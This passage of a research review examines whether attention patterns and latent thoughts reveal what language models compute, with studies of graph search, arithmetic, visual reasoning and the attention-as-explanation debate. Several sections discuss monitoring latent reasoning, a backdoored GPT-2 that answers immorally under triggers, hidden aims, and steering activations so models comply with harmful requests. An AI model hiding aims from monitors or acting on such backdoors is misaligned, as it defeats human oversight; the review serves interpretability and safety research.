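| CODI, six latent thoughts | 43.7% | 55.6% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | not reported |
| Answer only | 19.1% | 30.9% |

### Searching a graph

In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) give the clearest account of attention in latent reasoning, because they worked out what the attention patterns should look like before measuring them. Their task uses a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way edges. The model sees the list of edges, two candidate nodes and a starting node. Exactly one candidate can be reached from the starting node, and the model must decide which.

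Zhu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can solve this with as many latent thoughts as the graph's diameter, the longest distance between two nodes. The best known method for written reasoning in a fixed-depth model takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes. Nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many steps, so the gap could turn out to be smaller.

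The prompt gives each edge as three tokens: its source node, its target node and a marker that ends the edge. In the first layer, two heads copy the nodes to the marker, which then holds the complete edge. One head attends two tokens back and copies the source, and the other attends one token back and copies the target. At tokens where a head has nothing to copy, it attends to the first token in the prompt, which serves as an attention sink.

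In the second layer, the current thought acts as the query, and the source node stored at each edge marker acts as the key. The score is high if the thought already contains that source. The head then copies the edge's target into the thought. Finally, the feedforward layer removes nodes with very small weights and makes the remaining weights equal. After c steps, the thought is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ u_v, summed over all nodes v in V_c

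where V_c is the set of nodes reachable in at most c steps and u_v is the vector for node v. The thought is a "superposition", an even mixture of every node reached so far.

An example graph has nodes A, B, C and D and edges A→B, B→C and D→B. The start is A, and the candidates are C and D. The token for A is the starting thought.

| | Thought used as the query | Attention on A→B | Attention on B→C | Attention on D→B | Next thought |
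| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1 | A | about 1 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.71 A + 0.71 B |
| Step 2 | 0.71 A + 0.71 B | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0 | 0.58 A + 0.58 B + 0.58 C |

In step 1, only A→B starts from a node in the thought, so it gets nearly all the attention and the head adds B. In step 2, A→B and B→C both start from nodes in the thought, so the head copies B again and adds C, and the feedforward layer evens out the weights. D→B never gets attention because no edge leads into D, so D never enters the thought. To answer, the model compares the candidates with the last thought, which contains C but not D. If A also had an edge to a node E, the first thought would hold both B and E, whereas a written chain would have to follow only one.

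To see whether training produces this solution, Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model with eight heads per layer from scratch. They used the three- and four-step problems from ProsQA, a logic dataset that Hao and colleagues built. With Coconut, the model got nearly all of them right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The same model got about 75% right both with written steps and with no steps, and a 12-layer model with written steps got 83%.

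The first layer matched the theory closely. In the attention map the researchers show, each edge marker put nearly all its attention on its own source and target. For the second layer, they added up the attention each edge received over its three tokens and all eight heads, so the total for all edges in a problem is at most 8. "Frontier" edges start from the nodes reached most recently, and "optimal" edges are the frontier edges on the training solution.

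| Average attention per edge | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source not reached | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Source reached | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Frontier edges only | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Optimal edges only | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

As predicted, edges from reached nodes got more attention than the others at every step. But the trained model gave more attention to edges on the frontier, and most of all to the optimal edge, which leads to the answer, whereas in the theory the thought spreads its attention evenly over all edges from reached nodes. By step 4, an optimal edge got nearly eight times as much attention as the average edge from a reached node. Some of the decline along the second row is expected, because more edges share the attention as the search spreads. The trained model seems to run a prioritised search rather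 than the exhaustive one described in the proof.

The researchers suspected that the training data caused this preference, because Coconut's training stages always show the optimal path. They trained another model to predict a random frontier node at each stage instead. It was just as accurate, and its thoughts resembled the different groups of nodes in much the same way as the original model's. So the preference doesn't depend entirely on being shown the best path, and Zhu and colleagues don't settle what causes it.

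The central claim is that a thought contains the nodes reached so far. Attention showed only which edges each thought drew on, so the researchers also compared each thought with the vector of every node. Reached nodes were much more similar to the thought than unreached ones, and frontier and optimal nodes were more similar still. Neither measurement tests for causation.

This task is also unusually well suited to attention analysis. The second layer alone shows only that thoughts attend to edge markers, which are identical punctuation throughout the prompt. This pattern can be interpreted only because the first layer had copied each edge's endpoints to its marker, and because the task's designers knew which marker belonged to which edge. Nobody has a comparable mapping for a real conversation.

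### Arithmetic in six thoughts

For each of CODI's latent thoughts on school mathematics, Shen and colleagues listed the ten tokens it attended to most, averaging attention over all layers and heads. They also decoded each thought by comparing it with the vectors of words in the vocabulary, much as the logit lens does. In their example, the second thought attends to "1" and "7" and decodes to "7". Attention shows the operands and decoding shows the result, but the researchers had to infer that the operation was multiplication.

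The example is weak because 1 × 7 equals 7, so a thought that merely copied the 7 would look the same. A broader check supports the decoding, though not the attention maps. On problems the model solved, the researchers compared the five most likely decoded words with the intermediate results in the reference solution. These matched in 97.1% of problems with one intermediate result and 75.0% of those with three.

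Shen and colleagues also noticed that a thought with no apparent meaning comes between each result and the next. In *Scratchpad Thinking*, Goyal, Peters and colleagues (2025) proposed that this reflects a cycle in which even-numbered thoughts store numbers and odd-numbered thoughts calculate with them. Disturbing numerical features did the most damage at the even-numbered thoughts. When they forced the model to answer early, accuracy jumped after the odd-numbered ones.

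In a reproduction with GPT-2, the odd-numbered thoughts decoded to intermediate results and the even-numbered ones to seemingly random characters. But each even-numbered thought attended mostly to the thought just before it, and later calculations that needed a result attended to the even-numbered thought rather than the one that had produced it. This suggests that the even-numbered thoughts pass the results on. It is the best example in latent reasoning of attention revealing something that a simple reading of the vectors misses. A probe trained on the even-numbered thoughts might still find the results, stored in a form that doesn't resemble any word.

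Patching experiments on a CODI version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct fit this account only in part. The prompts came from 20 templates for problems with two intermediate values. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 people, then every member recruits 2 more, so the intermediate values are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24. The first value appeared in the logit lens at the third latent thought and the second at the fifth.

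To test whether the model uses these values, the researchers replaced one thought at a time with an average from other prompts. Replacing the third or fifth thought did not affect accuracy if the other prompts had the same intermediate value, but lowered accuracy if they had a different one. So these two thoughts hold the intermediate results, a finding that did not require attention maps.

Neither replacement made a difference at the remaining thoughts. If later steps relied on a copy held in the even-numbered thoughts, putting a different number there should have hurt performance. The two models may differ, or the studies may start counting from different vectors. The marker that opens the latent mode also produces a vector, and counting it would make every even-numbered thought odd. Until someone runs the same patches on both models with the same numbering, the alternation between storage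 and calculation remains a plausible description of one small model.

### Sequential tasks: a less regular pattern

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, first released in February 2026, found no such alternation. They trained a tiny CODI model, with three layers of two heads and six latent thoughts, on a task where each step needs the result of the one before:

s₁ = x₁, and sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

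With inputs 3, 4 and 5, the model has to compute s₂ = 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 and then s₃ = 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which leaves 16 after subtracting 50. Liang and Pan call the 13 a bridge state. The question is whether the model computes the bridge state in its latent thoughts.

It does, at all six latent thoughts. The logit lens recovered the bridge state at each one, with average probabilities between 0.36 and 0.71, and linear probes recovered it almost perfectly. In several heads, the position just before the answer attended strongly to the last input, x₃, in the prompt. Probes recovered x₃ at that position but not from the latent thoughts. So the thoughts carry the bridge state (13), x₃ (5) comes straight from the prompt, and the model combines them only at the end.

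Attention maps suggested the direct route for x₃, and Liang and Pan confirmed it by patching. They changed x₃ so that the model answered wrongly, then restored activations from the original run. Restoring them at the latent thoughts never recovered the right answer, but restoring them just before the answer, after the second layer, always did.

For the bridge state, they tried two kinds of intervention. In one, they blocked the answer position's attention to the latent thoughts and to the markers on either side, which cut accuracy from 100% to 3.8%. They then unblocked one position at a time. In the other, they took two problems with the same last input but different bridge states, copied the residual stream at one position from the second problem into the first, and counted how often the model then gave the second problem's answer.

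| Position | Accuracy with only this position unblocked | Answers that switched after copying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening marker | 4.9% | 90.1% |
| Thought 1 | 87% | 80.1% |
| Thought 2 | 97% | 71.5% |
| Thought 5 | 47% | 0.5% |
| Thought 6 | 28% | about 0% |
| Closing marker | 4% | about 0% |

Thoughts 3 and 4 gave 94% and 80% in the first test. The two columns differ most at the opening marker. The answer position gets almost nothing useful from attending to it, so a map of what the answer attends to would miss it altogether. Yet changing the marker changes nearly every answer, because all the latent thoughts develop from that vector. The fifth thought, by contrast, holds enough information for the model to answer almost half the problems, but changing it has no effect while the model can still read the earlier thoughts.

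The step-by-step pattern did not hold on longer problems. With three steps, most of the trained models formed both bridge states. With four or more, up to 31, only the last one or two bridge states could be decoded. Giving the model up to 20 latent thoughts, or up to seven layers, did not recover the missing states. In the attention maps, the answer position still attended directly to the last input, as it had on short problems, so this feature did not show whether the model worked through every step or only the last few.

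Liang and Pan attribute the shortcut to multiplications that discard information about earlier inputs. Modulo 50, multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible results, so most of that information is lost. If the greatest common divisor of the multiplier and the modulus is d, the step merges d states into one. Only 20 of the 49 possible multipliers merge no states, so a long problem has, on average, fewer than one step after the last merging step. A model that tracks only the end of the calculation can therefore do fairly well.

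When the arithmetic is modulo a prime such as 41, no step turns different values into the same one, so every input affects the final answer. On these problems, the model's accuracy dropped sharply and the bridge states disappeared from its latent thoughts. An artificial task without arithmetic gave the same results when the researchers varied how much information each step destroyed. A readable chain of latent thoughts may therefore be a feature of problems that are short or whose steps discard information.

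Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, studied much larger Coconut-style models, with up to 8 billion parameters, and also found that the early latent thoughts matter most. A linear map could turn latent thoughts into good approximations of the vectors for written reasoning steps, but the most likely decoded word was correct only 38% of the time. The study used decoding and interventions instead of attention maps, so the attention findings still come from models of about a billion parameters or fewer.

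### Honest and deceptive latent reasoning

None of these studies compares attention in honest and deceptive latent reasoning. Their tasks are graph search and arithmetic, which don't involve deception. Ramjee's GPT-2 model would be a good starting point, since probes become gradually less able to detect its immoral reasoning between the first latent thought and the sixth. Researchers could measure how much the answer attends to each thought with and without the arming trigger. They would need to exclude attention to the trigger itself and include a control trigger that accompanies moral reasoning.

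A cleaner comparison would be harder to build for latent reasoning than for written reasoning. Merrill and Srivastava could get honest and deceptive traces from the same prompt, but Coconut and CODI generate latent thoughts without random sampling, so the same prompt always produces the same thoughts. Shen and colleagues suggest adding controlled randomness to CODI so that it can explore several solutions. The same change would let researchers collect both honest and deceptive latent reasoning from a single prompt.

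## Does attending to a latent thought mean the model uses it?

In Liang and Pan's small model, the answer barely attended to the marker that opened the latent reasoning, yet changing that marker changed nearly every answer. A model can also attend to latent thoughts that make no difference to its answer.

### Attention lift

*MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) treats attention as evidence that a model uses its latent thoughts. The MUX training method is like CODI, but also trains each latent thought to encode the words of one written step.

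The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with each method on school mathematics. They measured the last layer's attention at five tokens, a marker followed by "The answer is:", and calculated

attention lift = α / (K / N)

where α is the total attention weight on the K latent thoughts and N is the number of preceding tokens. If 6 latent thoughts among 60 tokens receive 0.20 of the attention, they make up 0.10 of the context, so their lift is 2. A lift of 1 means that they get exactly their share.

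| Tokens measured | Lift with MUX | Lift with CODI | Problems where the MUX model attended more to its thoughts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five | 0.633 | 0.542 | 85.1% |
| Colon only | 0.544 | 0.295 | 91.8% |

Suleymanzade and colleagues conclude that the MUX model makes more effective use of its thoughts. But every lift in the table is below 1, so both models gave their thoughts less than a proportional share of attention. An attention sink could produce such values even if the models didn't neglect their thoughts, because it lowers the lift of everything else. If the first token took half the attention, the average lift of the remaining tokens would be about 0.5. Attention to ordinary words in the question would be a better baseline than a proportional share.

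The measurement also misses any information that passed from the thoughts to the answer in earlier layers. The lift at the colon was nearly twice as high with MUX, but accuracy on the main test was only about one percentage point higher (56.7% against 55.6%).

Suleymanzade and colleagues also prove that CODI's type of training doesn't force the answer to attend to the thoughts. The model can match the teacher's vector with almost no attention on the thoughts if it can approximate that vector by mixing the value vectors of the other tokens. They prove a minimum level of attention for MUX, but it is high only if the answer position already favours the encoded steps over the rest of the context. None of this shows whether the answer would change without the thoughts.

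### More attention to zeros than to thoughts

Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that answer questions about images use their latent thoughts, in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* Before answering, these models generate a short block of latent vectors meant to represent a helpful intermediate image, usually a close-up of the relevant part. The researchers removed these vectors or replaced them with zeros, random noise or vectors from an unrelated image.

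The table shows how much attention the reasoning tokens after the block gave to the block, averaged over heads and layers. The accuracy figures are for VisCoT, a dataset used to train all three models.

| Model | Attention to own vectors | Attention to zeros | Accuracy with own vectors | Accuracy with zeros | Accuracy with vectors removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LanteRn, before reinforcement learning | 0.46% | 2.23% | 78% | 79% | 79% |
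| LVR | 4.02% | 5.20% | 73% | 76% | 78% |
| Monet, after reinforcement learning | 1.92% | 7.08% | 83% | 85% | 83% |

All three models attended more to the zeros than to their own vectors, and none lost accuracy. Viveiros and colleagues don't explain the extra attention, but it may follow from the attention formula. In the first layer, a zero vector has a key of zero, so its score is 0 for every query. Some models add a constant to each key, but the score still doesn't depend on what the vector contained. A score of 0 can be higher than the original vector's score. If a head gave the original vector a score of −2, replacing it with zeros would multiply its weight relative to the other tokens by e², or about 7.4. The value vector would also be zero, so the head would copy nothing from that position.

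This fits LanteRn, where attention to the block rose most in the first quarter of the layers, from 0.05% to 4.34%. It doesn't fully explain Monet, where the rise was just as large in the last quarter. By then, earlier layers have added their outputs, so the positions no longer hold zeros and may have become attention sinks.

Viveiros and colleagues ran the replacements on six trained versions of four models, with three datasets. A model's own vectors did not do significantly better than all four alternatives in any of the 18 combinations. If even one uninformative replacement preserves accuracy, the model didn't need the information in its vectors. However, comparing against the best of four alternatives can hide a small benefit, especially on the two datasets with fewer than 300 questions.

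Some changes to the vectors lowered scores a lot. On GQA, another set of questions about images, the version of Monet from before reinforcement learning fell from 70.2% to 33.8% when the vectors were replaced with zeros, and to 33.1% when they were removed. With vectors from an unrelated image, it still scored 69.8%. This version needed plausible vectors in those positions, but they didn't have to come from the right image.

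The researchers attribute this to the training data. A close-up adds little when the model can already see the whole image, and a version of LanteRn trained with meaningless placeholders did as well as one given ideal vectors (both 79%). When they hid the relevant part of the image during training, so that only the ideal vectors showed it, the model did learn to use them, scoring 75% with ideal vectors and 59–61% with uninformative ones.

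They also built a puzzle in which the model has to rotate a Tetris-like shape and pick the result from four options. LanteRn scored 86% when given ideal vectors showing the rotation, and 25–30%, close to guessing, when given uninformative ones. It reached only 33% with the vectors it generated itself, so it had learned to rely on latent vectors without learning to produce good ones.

The paper reports attention only for the original models. Measuring it in the puzzle model too would test whether attention shows that a model relies on its latent vectors, because the puzzle model depends on the content of those vectors and the original LanteRn doesn't.

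### Swapping and removing thoughts in text models

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), Zhang, Tang and colleagues used ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about categories, to train four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to reason both in writing and with five Coconut-style latent thoughts. They then gave the models questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and swapped the reasoning between unrelated questions.

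| Model | Accuracy with written reasoning, before and after the swap | Accuracy with latent thoughts, before and after the swap | Answers changed by the swap, written / latent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 52.8% / 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 73.1% / 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 62.3% / 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 74.9% / 23.1% |

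They also tried to make the models comply with harmful requests by pushing activations away from a direction that marks a request as malicious. In the two Llama models, this worked for 50% and 58% of requests when applied to written reasoning, but for 5% and 0% when applied to latent thoughts. In Qwen, the rates were close, at 11.9% for written reasoning and 9.6% for latent thoughts. Written reasoning probably gave them more than five tokens to change, which would make the comparison uneven.

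Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that latent thoughts are placeholders is too broad, because the models learned latent reasoning on logic puzzles, and an exam that mostly tests knowledge may not require it. The swap also changed between 8% and 23% of answers, so the thoughts may have influenced some answers even though they didn't improve accuracy.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) avoided the mismatch by training and testing on the same tasks. Dilgren and Wiegreffe stopped latent reasoning after zero to five of its six thoughts and checked whether the model still gave the answer it gave with all six. On ProntoQA and ProsQA, Coconut and CODI models rarely needed any of their thoughts. Models that reasoned in writing needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning. On the mathematics problems, every model needed at least some of its thoughts.

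Zhu and colleagues also used graph problems from ProsQA, and found attention patterns that look like a search. Their model had two layers and may have needed several passes to complete the search. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, which have 12 and 16 layers and may be able to complete the search while processing the prompt. An attention map that shows a search in latent thoughts therefore doesn't establish that the answer depends on that search.

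GPT-2 still reached 98% accuracy on ProsQA when trained with Coconut, compared with 76% when trained to answer directly. But Coconut training also includes written solutions, which the direct model never saw. To separate the effect of the latent thoughts from that of the training, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could each answer directly, after latent thoughts, or after written steps. On both logic datasets, Coconut's thoughts then gave no advantage over a direct answer, so its improvement had come from the training. CODI's thoughts made a difference of at most 0.4 percentage points.

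The same experiment on mathematics gave mixed results. CODI's thoughts raised accuracy by 5.9 points in GPT-2 but lowered it by 2.4 points in Llama, and Coconut's changed it by less than one point in either model. This seems to conflict with the finding that models need some of their thoughts for mathematics, but a model that has always answered after latent thoughts may depend on them partly because it never learned to answer without them.

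Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, ran similar tests on a chess model before and after reinforcement learning, which raised its share of legal moves from 48% to 61%. Replacing the latent thoughts with one fixed vector or with random noise made no detectable difference at either stage. Removing them made performance slightly worse. Replacing them with zeros left only 1% of moves legal before reinforcement learning and 9% after it.

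Replacing the chess model's latent thoughts with noise did no harm, which shows that the model didn't need what they contained. Testing only zeros would have wrongly suggested that it relied heavily on them. Zeros are unlike anything the model processed in training, and they may also draw attention away from the description of the board, as they drew extra attention in the visual models.

### When latent thoughts are needed

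The patching and blocking tests on small CODI models doing arithmetic showed that some latent thoughts do matter. When the models solved a mathematics problem, Dilgren and Wiegreffe could decode a complete correct solution from the latent thoughts up to 65–93% of the time, depending on the model.

Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. In most of the cases where the model uses its latent thoughts, they hold a result that the prompt doesn't state and that the model can't easily compute in one pass, such as a product that a later step needs. A close-up of an image the model can already see adds little, as does a chain of categories that a 12-layer model can follow without extra steps. Model size matters for the same reason. Liang and Pan's model had only three layers, so it had more to gain from extra passes.

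Training matters too, as LanteRn showed by hiding part of the image. The choice of replacement also matters, because removing a thought or setting it to zero tests whether the model needs something in that position, while swapping in a thought from another problem tests whether it needs the right content. The second test matters more for a monitor meant to read latent thoughts.

### How attention makes a hidden variable readable

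An ordinary model can also hold information that it hasn't put into words. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, studied this mainly in Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 64 layers. Each prompt contained a passage in an unnamed language and a table that assigned symbols to four languages. One question asked for the symbol that matched the passage's language. A control question asked whether the passage contained a question mark, which the model can answer without identifying the language.

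A linear probe at the end of the prompt identified the language in every version. It was right 57.5% of the time even for the control question, compared with at most 9% when Mazaheri shuffled the labels. The Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, estimates which words an activation would make the model likely to say. But with this lens, the language was much easier to read when the question required it.

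To find out what made the language readable, Mazaheri copied activations from a run with a passage in another language. Copying the attention output at layer 39 moved the lens reading 85% as far as copying the whole residual stream. For the control question, copying the same output had about a sixteenth of the effect. Attention seems to bring the language to the end of the prompt in a readable form, mostly when the model needs it there. The experiment tested attention outputs, so it doesn't show that an attention pattern would reveal the language.

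A variable that can be read from the model may still have little effect on its answer. Copying the residual stream at layer 39 switched the model to the symbol for the other language in 29 of 80 cases. Copying the attention output changed the lens reading almost as much, but switched the symbol in only one case. Mazaheri found that copying the attention output did shift the model's preference towards that symbol, but only about a seventh as much as copying the residual stream did.

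If hidden aims behave like this, a probe trained on labelled examples might detect one even during an unrelated task. A lens that shows what a model is ready to say could miss the aim until the model is asked a question whose answer depends on it, so auditors should ask such questions. Even clearly detecting the aim wouldn't show that it affects the model's behaviour. The analogy may not hold, since every sentence of a passage shows which language it is in, while an aim may leave far fewer traces.

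### Monitoring written and latent reasoning

If reading latent thoughts is unreliable, latent reasoning might be much harder to monitor than written reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared the two in versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The researchers added hints such as "I think the answer is 1020" to some prompts, and counted the model as relying on a hint if the hint changed its answer to the one suggested. They fine-tuned the models to rely on hints more often, then tested whether monitors could detect this reliance without seeing the model's answer to the prompt without the hint.

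The best monitor in most cases was an attention probe, which read the answer's activations, not attention patterns. The table gives its AUROC on new datasets and the change from the training dataset. SIM-CoT is a variant of CODI that also trains each thought to encode one written step.

| Type of reasoning | New mathematics dataset | Change | New question-answering dataset | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
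| None | 0.90 | −0.01 | 0.88 | −0.06 |
| Written | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| Latent, CODI | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.74 | −0.17 |
| Latent, SIM-CoT | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.53 | −0.25 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether reasoning is written or latent. The probe results support this for mathematics. For question answering, the type of reasoning did matter, since the probe lost much more accuracy on new data when the model used latent reasoning. The lack of readable text can't fully explain this loss, because the probe did best on the model that didn't reason at all.

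Written reasoning also revealed reliance on hints much more clearly in mathematics than in question answering. In mathematics, the model's answer contradicted its last calculation 79% of the time when it relied on a hint, compared with 4% otherwise. In question answering, the reasoning didn't mention the chosen option in 26% of cases when the model relied on a hint, compared with 7% otherwise. A model can easily write a plausible argument for any option, so a monitor that reads the argument gets less evidence of whether the model used the hint.

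These results offer limited reassurance about hidden aims. The researchers labelled each case by removing the hint from the prompt and running the model again. A hidden aim isn't in the prompt, so researchers can't remove it this way to see what the model would have answered otherwise. The latent thoughts may also have played little part in the question-answering results, since Ferreira and colleagues note that removing them on such tasks did not lower accuracy in earlier studies.

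Ramjee's GPT-2 model, which gives immoral answers when its prompt contains both triggers, would allow a more direct test. When answering, the model can attend to the arming trigger itself as well as to the latent thoughts. Researchers could keep both triggers in the prompt and replace the latent thoughts with those from a run without the arming trigger. If the answers stayed immoral, a probe could still use the latent thoughts to detect the planted behaviour, but changing them wouldn't stop it.

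## When does an attention pattern explain what a model did?

The replacement tests on latent thoughts showed that a model can attend to something it doesn't need. Researchers have argued since 2019 about the similar question of whether a model's strong attention to a word explains its answer.

The argument began with recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and update a running state. The networks at the centre of the debate read the text in both directions. A single attention layer then gave each word's state a weight, and a final layer classified the weighted sum. Each word had only one weight, so it was tempting to highlight the words with the most weight as the reason for the classification.

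### Different patterns, same prediction

If attention weights explained a model's prediction, we would expect them to agree with other measures of which words matter, and we would expect different weights to produce different predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested both expectations in *Attention is not Explanation*.

They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in each word, and with the effect of leaving each word out. The table gives the agreement as Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. A range means the two classes had different values.

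| Task | Recurrent network, gradients | Recurrent network, words left out | Averaging network, gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of single sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |

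The averaging network in the last column processes each word separately before attention, so the weight on a word concerns only that word. In a recurrent network, the state at each word also contains information from other words. Jain and Wallace suspect that this is why agreement was weaker for the recurrent network.

"Attention is not Explanation" tests whether changing a model's attention weights changes its prediction. The paper shuffles each text's weights 100 times while keeping the hidden states fixed. It also searches for weights that differ as much as possible from the originals but move the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead and gave the same prediction, 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive. Shuffling this review's weights changed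 the prediction by a median of 0.006.

Many texts in every dataset had such alternatives. The clearest exception was the records of patients with diabetes, where moving the attention changed the prediction, probably because a few words reveal the diagnosis.

Jain and Wallace concluded that highlighting the attended words doesn't show why the model made its prediction. They acknowledged that the network might be unlikely to produce the alternative attention weights on its own. Bhardwaj and colleagues later raised a similar objection to the proof that many attention patterns can give the same head output.

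### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights, because it picked new ones separately for each text and ignored the part of the network that computes the weights.

They first checked whether the tasks needed attention by forcing all the attention weights to be equal. On two news-topic tasks, one of which was telling hockey from baseball, the F1 score fell by less than 0.01. They dropped these tasks, since attention can hardly explain predictions that don't need it. They also retrained the original network from eight random starting points. For records of patients without diabetes, the attention patterns varied a lot between these runs, so it is less surprising to find very different alternative patterns there.

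Next they trained whole networks to imitate the original's predictions while attending differently. For each text, training minimised

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where TVD is the difference between the two networks' predictions, KL is the difference between their attention patterns, and λ sets the trade-off. The imitators matched the original F1 scores, and their patterns differed from the originals by 0.41 to 0.51 on a scale that ends at 0.69. So a single network, applied consistently to all texts, can also reach the same predictions with quite different attention. Jain and Wallace's finding survived, although their text-by-text search had exaggerated it.

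Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the patterns were useful to another model. They trained a simple classifier that processes each word separately and weights the words by a fixed attention pattern. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Task | Equal weights | Weights it learned itself | Original network's weights | Imitator's weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
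| Type of anaemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every task, while the imitator's weights were much worse on three of the four. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that trained attention captures something meaningful about the words. But the test measures whether the highlighted words are informative, not whether the network relied on them. An imitator could attend to "was" because its state there also contains information about "waste", which a classifier that gets only the word "was" can't use.

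The two sides also used different standards of explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful explanation, meaning one that reflects what the model actually computed. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that some definitions require only a plausible explanation, which a person would find convincing, and that several of these can coexist. They write that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". Plausibility isn't enough for detecting deception, because a monitor fails if it accepts a convincing but wrong account of an answer.

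### Why not use saliency?

Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked who needs the explanation and why. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, they observe that the user is usually a developer who wants to know which input words mattered most for a prediction. Input-saliency methods were designed for exactly this. One of them multiplies each word's input vector xᵢ by the gradient of the model's output f:

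saliencyᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

A gradient-based explanation takes into account the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes a single step. Computing the gradients requires only one backward pass, so using attention instead saves little computation. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients directly.

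An experiment by Serrano and Smith supports this view. Removing the features ranked highest by attention changed a model's decision less often than removing those ranked highest by gradients, according to *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022).

Saliency methods also have problems. Deleting a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. A list of important words is also a very limited explanation, since it might show that a user's opinion affected the answer but not which heads carried that information or in which layers. Bastings and Filippova agree that studying what attention does inside a model is a legitimate goal.

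### What carries over to modern language models?

Of the 22 studies in Bibal and colleagues' overview that tested a particular type of model, 14 included recurrent networks and only one used a GPT model. The tasks were mostly text classification, where attention may matter little. Bastings and Filippova report that making all attention weights equal makes a translation system substantially worse, while random weights barely affect text classifiers. Large language models also need attention to work, but this doesn't mean that each attention pattern explains what the model did.

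Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) analysed a transformer simple enough to solve on paper, in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*. It has one attention layer with several heads and a final linear layer W. For a single head, the output is

f = W Σₜ αₜvₜ = Σₜ αₜ(Wvₜ)

so token t contributes αₜ(Wvₜ). If Wvₜ is zero, the token contributes nothing, however much attention it gets. If Wvₜ is negative, attention to the token lowers the score, but the weight αₜ is positive either way. An attention pattern therefore can't show whether a word counted for or against the prediction.

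LIME, a method that deletes words at random and fits a linear model to the results, does better here. Lopardo and colleagues proved that its score for a token in this model is roughly proportional to

W(αₜvₜ − α′ₜv′ₜ)

where α′ₜ and v′ₜ are the weight and value that a blank token would have in the same place. The score therefore includes the direction of the token's effect and compares it with a baseline.

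These formulas don't extend to deeper models, but Lopardo and colleagues also trained a six-layer classifier. For one negative review, the first layer's average attention correlated at −0.42 with the LIME scores and at 0.67 with their absolute values. This result comes from only one text, but it suggests that attention can indicate which words matter without showing which way they push the prediction.

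The best evidence that attention can be useful in language models comes from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, where Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) used it to predict the results of ablations. They removed random parts of a prompt, measured how much less likely the model's answer became, and learned a coefficient θₕ for each head h that best predicted these effects:

influence(s) = Σₕ θₕaₕ(s)

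Here aₕ(s) is head h's total attention to a piece of text s, averaged over the tokens of the answer. For a new answer, the method uses only the attention weights and the learned coefficients. It performed about as well as methods that run many ablations on every example, even where a plain average over heads was quite inaccurate.

One example shows why heads need separate coefficients. When Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head in layer 19 attended to the three relevant distances (27, 21 and 25 yards), while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the match report.

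*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to images, with one attention feature for each of 1,152 heads. It uses only examples where the model's final answer was correct, so an estimator trained this way might not work on deceptive answers, which could depend on different heads. Even an accurate estimator would show which text influenced an answer, not whether the answer was deceptive.

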